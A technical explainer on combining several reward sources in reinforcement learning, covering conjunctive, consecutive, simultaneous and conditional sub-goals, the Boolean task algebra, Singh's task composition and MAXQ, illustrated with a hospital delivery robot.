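# Combining several reward sources in reinforcement learning: conjunctive, consecutive, simultaneous and conditional objectives

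## Sub-goal rewards and the four ways they relate

*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes this branch of machine learning as one in which an agent, such as a robot or a trading program, learns behaviour through trial and error in a dynamic environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. In the standard setting, a single reward function produces every reward. Many practical tasks have several parts, however, and a designer who cannot write one exact reward for the whole task can often write a reasonable one for each part. A part with its own reward function is a sub-goal. Reward source is a broader term for anything that issues its own stream of rewards, including a person who gives feedback.

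Sub-goals can relate to one another in four ways, according to a classification attributed to the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling. They are conjunctive if the agent must achieve all of them, consecutive if one follows another, simultaneous if the agent pursues several at once, and conditional if one applies only under some condition. The right way to combine their rewards depends on which relation holds. Most methods still start from a single objective, as Ropke (2026) describes in a dissertation on agents that reason about trade-offs.

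### The basic terms

Suppose a hospital robot collects blood samples from a ward and carries them to a laboratory. At each time step, the robot is in a state that includes its position, its battery charge, whether its tray holds a sample and whether the laboratory door is open. The robot chooses an action, such as driving forward, turning, gripping or pushing a door. The world then moves to a new state and the robot receives a reward.

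The usual model of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). Chan and Shelton (2001), in *An Electronic Market-Maker*, list its components: the possible states, actions and rewards, the probabilities of the starting states, and the probabilities of the next state and the next reward given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the past affects what happens next only through the present state. If the designer leaves the tray's contents out of the robot's state, the model loses this property, because the reward for reaching the laboratory depends on whether the robot visited the ward earlier.

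A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. In an MDP, at least one of the best policies involves no randomness. Random choices can help when the agent cannot observe the full state. Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a delivery agent that has no memory and cannot sense whether it is carrying cargo. With one customer to serve, its best policy at the central junction is to choose randomly between heading to the loading point and heading to the customer.

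The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects over time. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a delivery and γ is 0.9. A delivery on the fifth step is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or 6.56 points, and a delivery on the tenth step is worth 3.87.

A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. The discount γ can change which action has the highest Q-value. Suppose the robot is at a junction. The long corridor always leads to a delivery on the seventh step. A parked bed blocks the short corridor half the time, so the delivery comes on the fifth or tenth step with equal probability. With γ at 0.9, the long corridor has a Q-value of 5.31 and the short one 5.22, so the robot should take the long one. With γ at 0.8, the values are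 2.62 and 2.72, so it should take the short one.

Learning algorithms estimate Q-values from experience. In SARSA, which Chan and Shelton describe, the agent adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for its next state and action, then moves the old estimate a small part of the way towards that total. If the old estimate is 5, the reward 0, the next estimate 6, γ 0.9 and the step size 0.1, the total is 5.4 and the new estimate is 5.04. The agent then improves its policy by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state, apart from an occasional random action to explore. With two reward sources, each action has two Q-values instead of one, so "highest" is no longer well defined.

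### Why designers split the reward

The obvious reward for the hospital robot is 10 points for a delivery and nothing for anything else. An untrained robot moving at random will almost never deliver a sample to the right room, so it will go a long time without a reward to learn from. Once it does learn to deliver, the reward doesn't discourage it from leaving doors open, jolting the samples or running its battery flat. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the difficulty of designing rewards to the sequential nature of tasks, the sparsity of the learning signal and the many aspects of the behaviour that people want. Roy also observes that many researchers never face this problem because they work on established benchmarks that already have rewards. In a real application, the choice of reward can determine whether the project succeeds.

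Repairing a reward can introduce new mistakes. If the designer adds one point for every step that brings the robot nearer to the laboratory, the robot can step back and forth forever and collect a point on every second step. With γ at 0.99, this is worth about 50 points, while driving straight to the laboratory from five steps away and finishing the run is worth about 14.5. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the same problem with a runner whose intermediate goal is to beat the previous day's time. Unless the runner is also averse to getting slower, the best plan under that goal is to improve, get slower and improve again.

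Using a single number also forces the designer to fix how much success at one goal makes up for failure at another. If a delivery earns 10 points, a spill loses 4 and an open door loses 2, then a robot that delivers one sample, spills another and leaves the door open scores 4, which is more than it would score by staying on the charger. A designer who considers spills unacceptable has not expressed that in these rewards. Abel and Ho point out that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Reward numbers have meaning only through how they rank behaviours.

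Separate rewards let the designer put off deciding how to weigh them against each other, and they keep information that is lost in a total. In the example, a loss of 4 points could come from one spill or from two open doors. Shelton's illustration is a home entertainment system that selects television programmes and receives a reward equal to the number of people paying attention. A reward of 2 doesn't show which two people are watching, although the system could easily have kept track. Shelton also mentions lift scheduling, where the number of people served per minute competes with the average waiting time, and portfolio management, where profit competes with risk. These weights may change over time. If the agent receives each goal's rewards separately, it does not have to relearn everything from scratch after each change. When people choose their own numbers to reward the agent, their scales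 may also differ, so Shelton proposes a system of votes.

These advantages matter outside toy problems. Chan and Shelton built a simulated market-maker, a program that quotes prices at which it will buy and sell a security. Its possible rewards include the change in profit, the change in inventory (a large holding is risky) and measures of market quality such as the gap between the two quoted prices. Shelton (2001), in *Importance sampling for reinforcement learning with multiple objectives*, lists multiple objectives, scarce data and a partly hidden state as three serious problems that this application caused for existing algorithms. Importance sampling, the method in that thesis, reuses data from some policies to estimate the returns of others. It produces a whole surface of returns, which an agent can use to shift the balance between objectives as circumstances change.

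Skills learned separately can sometimes be reused in new tasks. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that an agent that has solved a set of base tasks can solve combinations of them built with "and", "or" and "not", without further learning. The proof makes the strict assumptions that all the tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics, that actions have no random outcomes, and that the rewards differ only in the states where a run ends. In a busy hospital corridor, for example, actions can have random outcomes. In *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (2018), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues also aim to reuse skills. They specify tasks in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until".

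In general, a designer has to combine sub-goals before optimising, and so must know how they relate. Training one policy per sub-goal and blending the results can fail. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that in one situation wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and in another wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the best paths for these two goals may take the rat straight to the big cheese and past both small ones, whereas the best path for the combined goal collects all three.

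### The four forms

Runs and return vectors are enough to define the forms. A run is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a condition on a run is either true or false of that run. A policy's return vector lists its average return from each reward source over many runs.

Sub-goals are conjunctive when a run succeeds only if the agent achieves all of them in that run. If gᵢ is 1 when the agent achieves sub-goal i and 0 otherwise, the score of a run is the product g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ. For the hospital robot, the sample must be in the laboratory and the door must be shut when the run ends. A delivery that leaves the door open scores 0, the same as no delivery. Success must be judged for each run because the return vector, which averages over runs, doesn't show whether the agent achieved the sub-goals together. One robot might deliver the sample and shut the door in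 half of its runs and do neither in the rest. Another might deliver but leave the door open in half of its runs, and wait outside a shut door in the other half. If each sub-goal pays 1 point, both robots have the return vector (0.5, 0.5), but the first succeeds in half of its runs and the second in none.

Consecutive sub-goals come in a fixed order. A run succeeds if the agent completes sub-goals 1 to n at times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ, and the reward for a later sub-goal counts only once the earlier ones are complete. The robot must collect the sample and then deliver it, so a trip to the laboratory with an empty tray earns no reward. Rewarding sub-goals in order requires a record of progress, which the contents of the tray provide here. If the state holds no such record, the designer can add a reward machine, a small finite state machine that tracks progress and selects the current reward function.

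When sub-goals are simultaneous, every source's reward counts at every step, and the aim is to make each entry of the return vector as high as possible. For example, the robot should be quick and drive smoothly throughout, so it loses one point of the first reward per time step and one point of the second per jolt. A fast policy might earn (−20, −9), a gentle policy (−35, −2) and a clumsy policy (−38, −5). The designer can discard the clumsy policy because it is worse than the gentle one on both rewards. Choosing between the fast and gentle policies requires a preference that the two reward functions don't contain. The designer has to supply it, most often as the weights in a weighted sum.

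"Conditional" covers two structures, a trigger and a constraint. A trigger is a condition on the current state that switches a sub-goal on or off. For example, a robot might have the sub-goal of recharging only when its battery is below 20 per cent. The reward that counts at time t is c(sₜ) × r(t), where c(sₜ) is 1 if the condition holds in state sₜ and 0 otherwise. Designers can easily omit the condition when they turn a verbal goal into a reward function. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland describe a robot whose goal is to dock with its charger whenever its battery is low, and express this as a reward of 100 for any action that immediately connects it to the charger and 0 for everything else. As written, that function also rewards the robot for docking when its battery is full.

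A constraint is a condition on the return vector. If the robot should be quick provided that spills stay rare, it maximises the return for speed among the policies whose expected number of spills stays below a limit, say one in 200 runs. The standard model for this is the constrained MDP. The robot can check a trigger at any moment by reading its battery gauge, but it can't check a constraint this way, because the rate of spills is a property of the policy over many runs. A single run with a spill does not show that the policy breaks the limit.

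### Telling the forms apart

Given a task described in ordinary language, a designer can usually identify the relation between its sub-goals by asking whether their order matters, whether partial success counts, and whether each sub-goal is always active.

| Form | Does order matter? | Does partial success count? | Is each sub-goal always active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | No | No | Yes, until the run ends |
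| Consecutive | Yes | Not for the task as a whole | No, one at a time |
| Simultaneous | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional: trigger | No | Depends on the sub-goal | No, only while the condition holds |
| Conditional: constraint | No | Yes for the main return, within the limit | Yes |

How sub-goals relate depends on what counts as success, though the agent's behaviour can suggest a different relation. Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, discusses an agent that must have both a hammer and a saw. If the tools are in different rooms, no single movement fits both the standard program for fetching the hammer and the one for fetching the saw, and a program that joins the two will almost certainly produce errors. Kaelbling's solution is a rule that sends the agent to the nearer tool first and then, still holding it, to the other. The agent appears to be following a sequence,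 but the goal is still conjunctive because either order will do. The same is true of a hospital robot that must pick up samples from two wards.

Confusing these two forms can make a task harder to learn or the result less efficient. A robot that must make ten pick-ups in a fixed order is always at one of 11 stages of progress. If the order is free, any of 1,024 subsets of the pick-ups may be complete. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) describes learning with ordinary reward machines as ill-suited to long tasks whose parts can be done in any order. A designer who imposes an arbitrary order avoids having to track so many combinations but may force the robot to take a longer route.

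Whether triggers can express consecutive sub-goals depends on what the state contains. The pair of triggers "deliver if the tray is full, otherwise collect" produces the same behaviour as "collect, then deliver". But if the robot must visit the nurses' desk before it enters the laboratory, and the state doesn't record the visit, a trigger has no condition to test. The designer then needs to add an explicit record of progress.

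Real tasks mix the forms. For example, the robot might have to collect a sample and then deliver it (consecutive), and end the run with the sample in the laboratory and the door shut (conjunctive). It might also have to be quick and drive smoothly throughout (simultaneous), recharge if its battery falls below 20 per cent (trigger), and spill at most one sample in 200 runs (constraint).

Even this list doesn't fully specify how the forms interact. If the battery runs low while a sample is on the tray, the designer has to say whether the robot interrupts the delivery to recharge or finishes it first. The designer also has to say whether time on the charger counts against the robot's speed. If it does, the reward for speed favours leaving the charger early. Otherwise, the robot can linger there without reducing that reward.

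### Kaelbling's goal language and the types of single goal

The definitions above are a formal reading of the four names, not Kaelbling's wording. Kaelbling's 1988 paper presents something somewhat different, a language called Gapps in which a programmer states an agent's goals and a compiler turns them into a circuit that picks an action on every cycle. Gapps has three primitive goal types: perform an action, achieve a condition (make it true as soon as possible) and maintain a condition (keep it true for as long as possible). The programmer combines them with "and", "or", "not" and "if".

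Several of the four forms have counterparts in Gapps. "And" corresponds to the conjunctive form, "if" corresponds to the trigger, and rules like the one for the hammer and the saw express sequences. The simultaneous form fits less well. An action in Gapps has separate components, such as the speeds of the two wheels and the words to speak, and the compiler can merge two actions if, for each component, they agree or one leaves it open. A robot can therefore drive and talk at the same time. But being quick and driving smoothly both concern wheel speed, so if one goal's program sets a high speed and the other's sets a low one, the merge fails instead of producing a compromise. Goals in Gapps either hold or don't, so unlike rewards, they provide no amounts to trade against each other and no averages to constrain.

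Later work on reinforcement learning took up some of the same relations. The 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describes a method by Satinder Singh that handles the consecutive form. The agent first learns elemental tasks, each bringing about one condition, and a gating function then learns to switch between them to reach the conditions in order. Shelton's paper on multiple reward sources divides earlier work on multiple goals into methods that add up the returns with fixed weights and methods that pursue one goal at a time, but it does not set out the four forms.

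Kaelbling's distinction between achievement and maintenance belongs to another classification, which sorts single goals by what they reward. Roboticists who use it often add approach and avoidance. An achievement goal rewards the agent when it comes within a set distance of the target state. A maintenance goal rewards it for every step it spends within that distance, and the run does not end there. An approach goal rewards each step that brings the agent closer, and an avoidance goal rewards each step that takes it further away. The hospital robot can use all four when it delivers a sample (achievement), keeps the tray level (maintenance), heads for the charger (approach) and keeps clear of patients (avoidance).

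The types describe individual reward functions and the four forms describe how several of them combine, so a designer needs both. The type of a sub-goal can also change during a run. Kaelbling's agent must achieve possession of the hammer and then maintain it while fetching the saw, just as the hospital robot must keep the sample on its tray after collecting it. Approach goals need care because a bonus for each step towards the laboratory, with no penalty for retreat, rewarded stepping back and forth. In Kaelbling's logic, "do not achieve a spill" and "maintain the absence of spills" are the same goal, and one spill is enough to break it, so a designer who can tolerate one spill in 200 runs needs a constraint instead.

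## Conjunctive sub-goals: all must be achieved

The simplest way to combine two rewards is to add them, perhaps with weights. But when sub-goals are conjunctive, a weighted sum can favour plans that never complete the task, whatever weights the designer picks.

### Why a weighted sum does not express "and"

Suppose the hospital robot must deliver a sample and leave the laboratory door shut, and each sub-goal is worth 1 point. The robot has three plans. Plan X always delivers the sample but leaves the door open. Plan X′ always leaves the door shut but never delivers the sample. Plan Y achieves both sub-goals with probability 0.45 and otherwise achieves neither. The expected return vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45).

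Let the weights w₁ and w₂ be non-negative and not both zero. Plan X scores w₁, plan X′ scores w₂ and plan Y scores 0.45(w₁ + w₂). The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so the better of X and X′ scores at least 0.5(w₁ + w₂), which is more than Y's score. No choice of weights therefore makes Y the best plan, even though it is the only one that ever completes the task. If the reward is instead 1 point for achieving both sub-goals in the same run and 0 otherwise, X and X′ score 0 and Y scores 0.45, so Y ranks first.

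The problem gets worse with more sub-goals. Suppose there are n of them, and for each one the robot has a plan that skips it and is certain to achieve the rest. Skipping the sub-goal with the smallest weight forfeits at most 1/n of the total reward. A plan that achieves everything with probability p, and otherwise nothing, therefore cannot be best if p is below 1 − 1/n. With ten sub-goals, a plan that completes the task in 89 per cent of runs has a lower expected reward than one that never completes it.

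Replacing the sum with the minimum of the two average returns does not help, because averages don't show whether the robot achieved both sub-goals in the same run. Tossing a coin before each run to choose between X and X′ gives average returns of (0.5, 0.5), both higher than Y's.

### The cost of rewarding only complete success

A joint reward is zero until the robot has achieved both sub-goals. Suppose an untrained robot delivers the sample in one run out of 100 and leaves the door shut in one out of 20, independently. About 6 per cent of runs would earn something if each sub-goal had its own reward, but only one run in 2,000 would earn the joint reward.

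One remedy is to keep the joint reward of 1 point and add a small bonus b for each sub-goal. Plans X and X′ each score b, while a plan that achieves both sub-goals with probability p and otherwise neither scores p(1 + 2b). For p below one half, this joint plan scores higher as long as b is less than p/(1 − 2p). That limit is 4.5 points when p is 0.45, 0.125 when p is 0.1, and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. The bonus must be smallest when joint success is rarest, which is when the robot most needs the help. The designer usually doesn't know p in advance, so they have to guess the trade-off parameter b.

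### Taking the minimum of separately learned values

Another approach is to learn each sub-goal separately, which makes rewards more frequent, and then combine the results. The agent scores each action by the smaller of its two Q-values, one for each sub-goal, and chooses the action with the highest score. The reasoning is that an action can be no better for achieving both sub-goals than it is for the one it serves worse.

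*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) uses this approximation for "and", and the maximum for "or". Both come from fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. Five basic conditions yield more than four billion logically distinct formulas, but with these approximations the method needs only ten value functions, one for each condition and one for its negation.

Using the minimum can still lead an agent to choose an action that makes success impossible. Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it can reach either a or b in two steps. If it goes right, it reaches c in three steps. A run ends when the agent reaches any of these places. Task 1 gives a reward of 1 for reaching a or c, and task 2 gives a reward of 1 for reaching b or c. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

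Going left is worth 0.9 for each task, because the agent can continue to a for task 1 or to b for task 2. Going right is worth 0.81 for each task. The minimum across tasks is therefore higher for left, so the agent goes left. It then has to choose between a and b, and neither satisfies both tasks. The true value of going left is 0, while going right would certainly have achieved both.

The two values of 0.9 describe different futures, one ending at a and the other at b, but taking their minimum assumes that both can happen. In general, the minimum is an upper bound, because no policy can earn more from the joint reward than from either single reward, though it may earn much less.

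Learning from the average of the two reward functions works in this case, since a and b then give half a point each and c gives a full point. Going left is worth 0.45 and going right is still worth 0.81. But if c were nine steps away, going right would be worth only 0.43 and the agent would again go left. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* also objects that averaging, which earlier work had used to approximate "and", rewards end states that satisfy only one task.

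Rough combinations can still save time if the agent keeps learning afterwards, because later experience can correct wrong estimates. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) used combined Q-values as the starting point for new tasks. Of the four combination methods it compared, averaging worked best for "and" tasks and taking the maximum worked best for "or" tasks, in both test domains. With nearly all the combinations, agents learned much better than with methods that started from nothing.

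### The Boolean task algebra

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman argue that the minimum fails because an ordinary Q-value covers only the nearest goal that the task rewards. An agent that has learned task 1 by heading for a may therefore have learned nothing about c. Their Boolean task algebra instead stores a separate value for every goal.

A goal here is any state in which a run can end, whether or not the current task rewards it. The extended Q-value Q̄(s, g, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally to end at goal g. While learning this value, the agent receives the task's ordinary reward everywhere except at goals other than g, where it receives a large penalty. The penalty keeps the agent from ending at a nearer goal while learning to reach g.

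To be large enough, the penalty must be no higher than the lowest ordinary reward and no higher than (r_min − r_max) × D, where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest possible rewards and D is the number of steps on the quickest route between the two states that are furthest apart. If rewards range from −0.1 to 2 and D is 20, the penalty must be −42 or lower.

The agent can then combine tasks with three operations, which it applies separately for each state, goal and action:

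- "A and B" is the minimum of Q̄_A and Q̄_B.
- "A or B" is the maximum of Q̄_A and Q̄_B.
- "Not A" is Q̄_U + Q̄_∅ − Q̄_A, where U is a task that gives every goal the highest final reward and ∅ is one that gives every goal the lowest.

If the final rewards are 2 and −0.1, for example, "not" swaps them. The agent finds the best goal for each action, then takes the action with the highest resulting value.

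In the example with a, b and c, suppose that arriving at a place the task doesn't accept gives a reward of 0 and that the penalty for ending at the wrong goal is −10.

| First action | Goal pursued | Task 1 | Task 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | a | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | b | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Left | c | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Right | a | −8.1 | −8.1 | −8.1 |
| Right | b | −8.1 | −8.1 | −8.1 |
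| Right | c | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The best entry for left is now 0 and the best for right is 0.81, so the agent goes right. The algebra takes the minimum across the tasks for each goal, then picks the best goal. The earlier method picked the best goal for each task before taking the minimum, so the two values it compared could come from different goals.

The theorem behind this relies on the strict assumptions described earlier, under which tasks differ only in their rewards where a run ends. The best route to a goal is then the same for every task. Let G be the sum of the rewards along that route, and let r₁ and r₂ be the two tasks' rewards at the goal. Their extended Q-values are G + r₁ and G + r₂. The minimum of these is G + min(r₁, r₂), which is the extended Q-value for a task whose reward at that goal is min(r₁, r₂). The same argument works for "or" and "not".

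The original proof uses undiscounted returns. *Skill Machines* (2022) gives a discounted version, which also requires the tasks to share the same discount, as they do in the example. The three operations obey all the laws of Boolean logic only if the tasks have just two possible final rewards, but they give correct values even when there are more. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) extends the logic to tasks with graded rewards.

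In this algebra, "and" means that the run must end in a single state that both tasks accept. It can express the goal of having the sample in the laboratory and the door shut, but it can express picking up samples from two wards only if the state records which pick-ups the robot has already made.

### What the experiments found

The 2020 paper first tested the algebra in Four Rooms, a grid world with a goal at the centre of each room. The agent received a reward of -0.1 for each step and 2 for reaching a rewarded goal. It learned two base tasks, reaching either top room and reaching either left room. Their conjunction is reaching the top-left room. By combining the base tasks, the agent could solve all 16 tasks possible with four goals, without further learning. An earlier method by Van Niekerk and colleagues, which handles only "or", can solve three tasks from two base tasks. In a version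 with 40 goals, the algebra needed six or seven base tasks (the paper's formula and one of its captions differ), compared with 40 for the earlier method. But each base task took more experience to learn, because the agent had to learn how to reach every goal.

A second test used a simple video game with squares and circles in three colours, which the agent saw only as images of 84 by 84 pixels. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could immediately collect a blue square. It could also collect anything blue or square, or anything that was one but not the other. A neural network estimated the values, so the theorem no longer guaranteed the best policy.

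The same paper then tested Four Rooms tasks that violate its assumptions. The tests added rewards along the way, let tasks end in different states and made moves slip in random directions. Over 100,000 runs per setting, most of the 16 combined policies remained optimal or very close to it.

Later work questioned whether the base tasks were needed. In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) proved that when there are only two possible final rewards, two value functions are enough, one for the task that rewards every goal and one for the task that rewards none. For any other task, the agent copies the values for wanted goals from the first and the values for unwanted goals from the second. To combine two tasks with "and", the agent takes the intersection of their sets of wanted goals. If one task accepts goals 2 and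 3 and another accepts goals 1 and 2, the agent uses the first value function only for goal 2.

Given this result, the algebra looks less like a way of blending skills, because the agent has already learned how to reach every goal and logic only selects which goals count. In grid worlds with 4, 8 and 16 goals, the two-function method reached the best policy sooner than the method with base tasks. In the video game, the original method needed fewer training steps per value function but more in total, and both methods ended with similar returns.

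### Random outcomes

If actions have random outcomes, storing a value for each goal can lead the agent to choose a worse action. Suppose goals d and e each satisfy both tasks. A lift takes the robot to d or e with equal probability in one step, and the stairs take it to d in three. With the same rewards and penalty as before, the lift is worth 1 and the stairs 0.81. But the lift's stored value for goal d is −4.5, the average of 1 for reaching d and −10 for reaching e. Its value for goal e is the same, so the robot takes the stairs.

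Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample in which every set of wanted goals has its own best action. There is one action for each non-empty set of goals. Each action leads to a random member of its set, and actions with larger sets carry smaller penalties. If the agent wants only one particular goal, the action for that goal alone is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and an action that adds a second goal is worth 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. If it wants both goals, the two-goal action is worth 0.875 and either single-goal action 0.5. With 16 goals there are 65,535 such sets, so no small collection of stored policies can cover them all.

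How much this matters in practice depends on the amount of randomness. In their grid world with 16 goals, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof raised the probability of a slipped move from 0 to 50 per cent, retraining the agent each time. Both methods stayed close to the best possible return when slips were rare and fell below it as slips became common. The original algebra fell further, perhaps because its repeated operations compound errors in the learned values. That difference disappeared in the video game, where the tasks needed fewer operations.

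Guarantees are weaker in stochastic environments. *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman) bounds the performance of a combined policy on a new task. The agent relies on existing skills when they are good enough. Otherwise, it learns a new skill, using the combined policy to speed up learning.

### Adding safety and continuous control

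The original algebra controls where a run ends but not what the agent passes through on the way. A robot with the task "reach the laboratory and not the isolation ward" could drive through the ward, since the run doesn't end there. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) adds penalties for passing through unwanted regions and offers two versions of safety. Under minimum violation, the agent passes through as few unwanted regions as it can, whichever they are. Under prioritised safety, it avoids certain regions completely, even if that requires a long detour, and then minimises its visits to the others.

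Each level of penalty is a fixed multiple of the one below it. If the penalty for an ordinary step is 0.1 and the multiplier is 50, the penalty is 5 for a step in an unwanted region, 250 for a step in a forbidden region, and 12,500 for ending at a goal other than the one pursued. The multiplier is roughly the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid an unwanted region, so it must be at least as large as the longest detour the agent could need. In an unfamiliar environment, the designer has to estimate the length of that detour or choose a very large multiplier.

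For worlds without randomness, Leahy and colleagues prove that "and", "or" and "not" all preserve minimum violation. Prioritised safety is harder to preserve, because the designer must train each "not" task separately and combining two of them can leave the agent going back and forth forever. One policy may store the best route around region A and another the best route around region B, while neither stores the best route around both. The proof therefore requires the designer to train for the combined prohibition in advance or to store extra routes. In the grid-world tests, combinations often worked without either precaution.

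Leahy and colleagues also extended the algebra to continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's wheels. Because an agent can't compare infinitely many forces one by one, it compares the values of task 1's best action and task 2's best action for each goal, and keeps the action with the lower value. This rule preserves minimum violation but not prioritised safety. They tested it in a physics simulation where a robot with a 96-number sensor reading had to reach objects of particular shapes and colours. The robot could, for example, reach a blue sphere while avoiding the other objects.

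These results are demonstrations more than measurements of reliability, because the researchers chose the best policies from four training runs and trained them for another million steps on the layout used in the demonstration. The penalties also made learning harder, since the agent's returns were very low when it began exploring. In the image-based grid world, the researchers therefore taught the agent to reach goals first and added the penalties later.

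### Recent work on cost, language and several targets

Learning to reach every goal is still the most demanding step. *Learning World Value Functions with Successor Representation and Vision Models* (Frasco, Jarvis and Nangue Tasse, 2026) makes it easier by separating what all goals share from what is specific to each. The agent learns one table of how its movements lead from state to state, and a vision model predicts where the rewards are. The agent can then combine the two to calculate the values for each goal. In two-dimensional navigation tasks, this method matched a version with perfect information, while standard methods failed when the rewards changed.

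The logical operations are also a convenient way to state tasks. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same minimum, maximum and negation to instructions in ordinary language.

Other work drops the requirement that one final state satisfy every sub-goal. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) computes the exact value of reaching several targets in any order before a deadline. For each target, it takes the minimum of how well the current state meets that target and how well the system can still reach the remaining targets from there. Both scores start from the same state, so the minimum no longer combines futures that cannot occur together. The method works even against a disturbance that opposes the agent at every moment, provided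 waiting never makes the rest of the task easier.

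## Consecutive sub-goals: one after another

When sub-goals come in a fixed order, the right action depends on which ones the agent has completed, so the hospital robot must keep track of whether it has collected the sample.

### Why order needs memory

Suppose the ward is at the west end of a corridor, the laboratory is ten steps away at the east end, and the robot's state records only its position. In every cell of the corridor, the robot should drive west before it has the sample and east afterwards. A policy that assigns one action to each cell can't do both. If the robot instead chooses its direction by coin toss at each step, it will eventually reach both ends, but getting from one to the other will take 100 steps on average.

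Rewards that depend only on position are also easy to exploit. Suppose the robot earns 1 point whenever it enters the ward and 1 point whenever it enters the laboratory. A round trip earns 2 points in 20 steps, or 0.1 a step. Stepping out of the ward and back in earns 1 point every two steps, or 0.5 a step, so the robot earns more by never delivering anything. Raising the laboratory's reward to 10 points makes the round trip worth 0.55 a step, but the robot can then earn 5 a step by going in and out of the laboratory with an empty tray.

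One extra bit of state solves both problems. The bit starts at 0. Entering the ward while the bit is 0 earns 1 point and sets the bit to 1. Entering the laboratory while the bit is 1 earns 1 point and sets it back to 0. Any other entry gives no reward. The robot can no longer collect the same reward twice in a row, so the round trip is the best it can do. Its policy can also depend on the bit, with "drive west" for 0 and "drive east" for 1.

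This technique, state augmentation, turns a task that depends on the past into an ordinary MDP. Adding one bit doubles the number of states. If the state already includes the contents of the tray, the robot doesn't need the extra bit.

### Composing elemental tasks

In *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*, Singh (1992) augmented the state to let an agent reuse skills. An elemental task is to reach one particular final state, and a composite task is a fixed sequence of elemental tasks. The state has an extra bit for each elemental task, which switches on when the agent first completes that task. The agent can earn a reward for completing a task in the sequence only if the bits for that task and all earlier ones are on and all other bits are off.

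Skills carry over because the Q-values of a composite task differ from those of its current part only by a constant:

Q(composite task, s, a) = Q(current part, s, a) + K

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the robot is four steps from the ward, and reaching the ward earns 20 points when that is the whole task. Driving towards the ward is then worth 16. Driving away for one step and then returning takes six steps, so it is worth 14. In the composite task, the robot earns the 20 points only for the delivery, which takes ten more steps from the ward. The two actions are now worth 6 and 4, each 10 less than before, so driving towards the ward is still better. The agent can keep its skill for reaching the ward and learn a single number, K = −10, for this stage.

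Singh's proof requires undiscounted returns, the same step costs in every task, and a single final state for each elemental task. With a discount, the later reward would shrink more the farther the robot was from the ward, so K would not be constant.

The agent doesn't know in advance which parts make up a composite task. It has several modules that each learn a set of Q-values, and a bias module that learns K. A gating module chooses which set of Q-values to use, based on the bits and a code for the current task. After each step, the learning algorithm makes the largest adjustment to the module whose prediction was closest. Each module gradually specialises in one elemental task.

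Singh tested this in a grid room of 8 by 8 cells with three marked places, A, B and C. The experiment had three elemental tasks (visiting each place) and three composite ones, such as visiting A, then B, then C. Composite tasks gave no reward until the end. An agent that learned all six tasks separately was better at first, because it quickly mastered the elemental ones, but it took much longer to learn the composite ones. Singh's agent started slowly, then learned all six rapidly once its gating module was roughly accurate.

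In another test, Singh trained one module to reach C, froze it, then added a second module and gave the agent a new task, visiting B and then C. The new module learned to reach B even though the agent had never practised reaching B as a separate task. When the first module was not frozen, the agent partly unlearned the route to C before it discovered how to divide the new task. Kaelbling (1996) notes in *Compositional Q-learning* that Tham and Prager later used Singh's method to control a simulated robot arm with several links.

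### MAXQ and the cost of solving subtasks separately

Many subtasks can end in more than one state. A robot leaving a room, for example, may have a choice of doors. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) presents a method for such cases. The designer arranges the subtasks in a hierarchy and gives each one a condition for ending and a list of permitted actions, which can include other subtasks. Each subtask also has a pseudo-reward, an extra reward used only during learning that is higher for some end states than for others.

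MAXQ divides each Q-value into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here V(a, s) is the expected reward while carrying out action or subtask a, and C(i, s, a) is the expected reward for finishing subtask i afterwards. Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. Each action gives a reward of −1, and a delivery gives 20. If the passenger is one square to the north and the destination is seven moves further on, the taxi needs ten actions, including picking the passenger up and putting them down, so the total reward is 10. MAXQ computes this total as the sum of −1 for moving north, 0 for finishing the drive to the passenger, −1 for finishing the pick-up and 12 for finishing the whole job.

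This division lets each subtask ignore facts that don't affect it. For example, the best way to drive to a given square doesn't depend on whether the passenger is on board. By leaving out such facts, MAXQ can represent the taxi problem with 632 stored values, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning.

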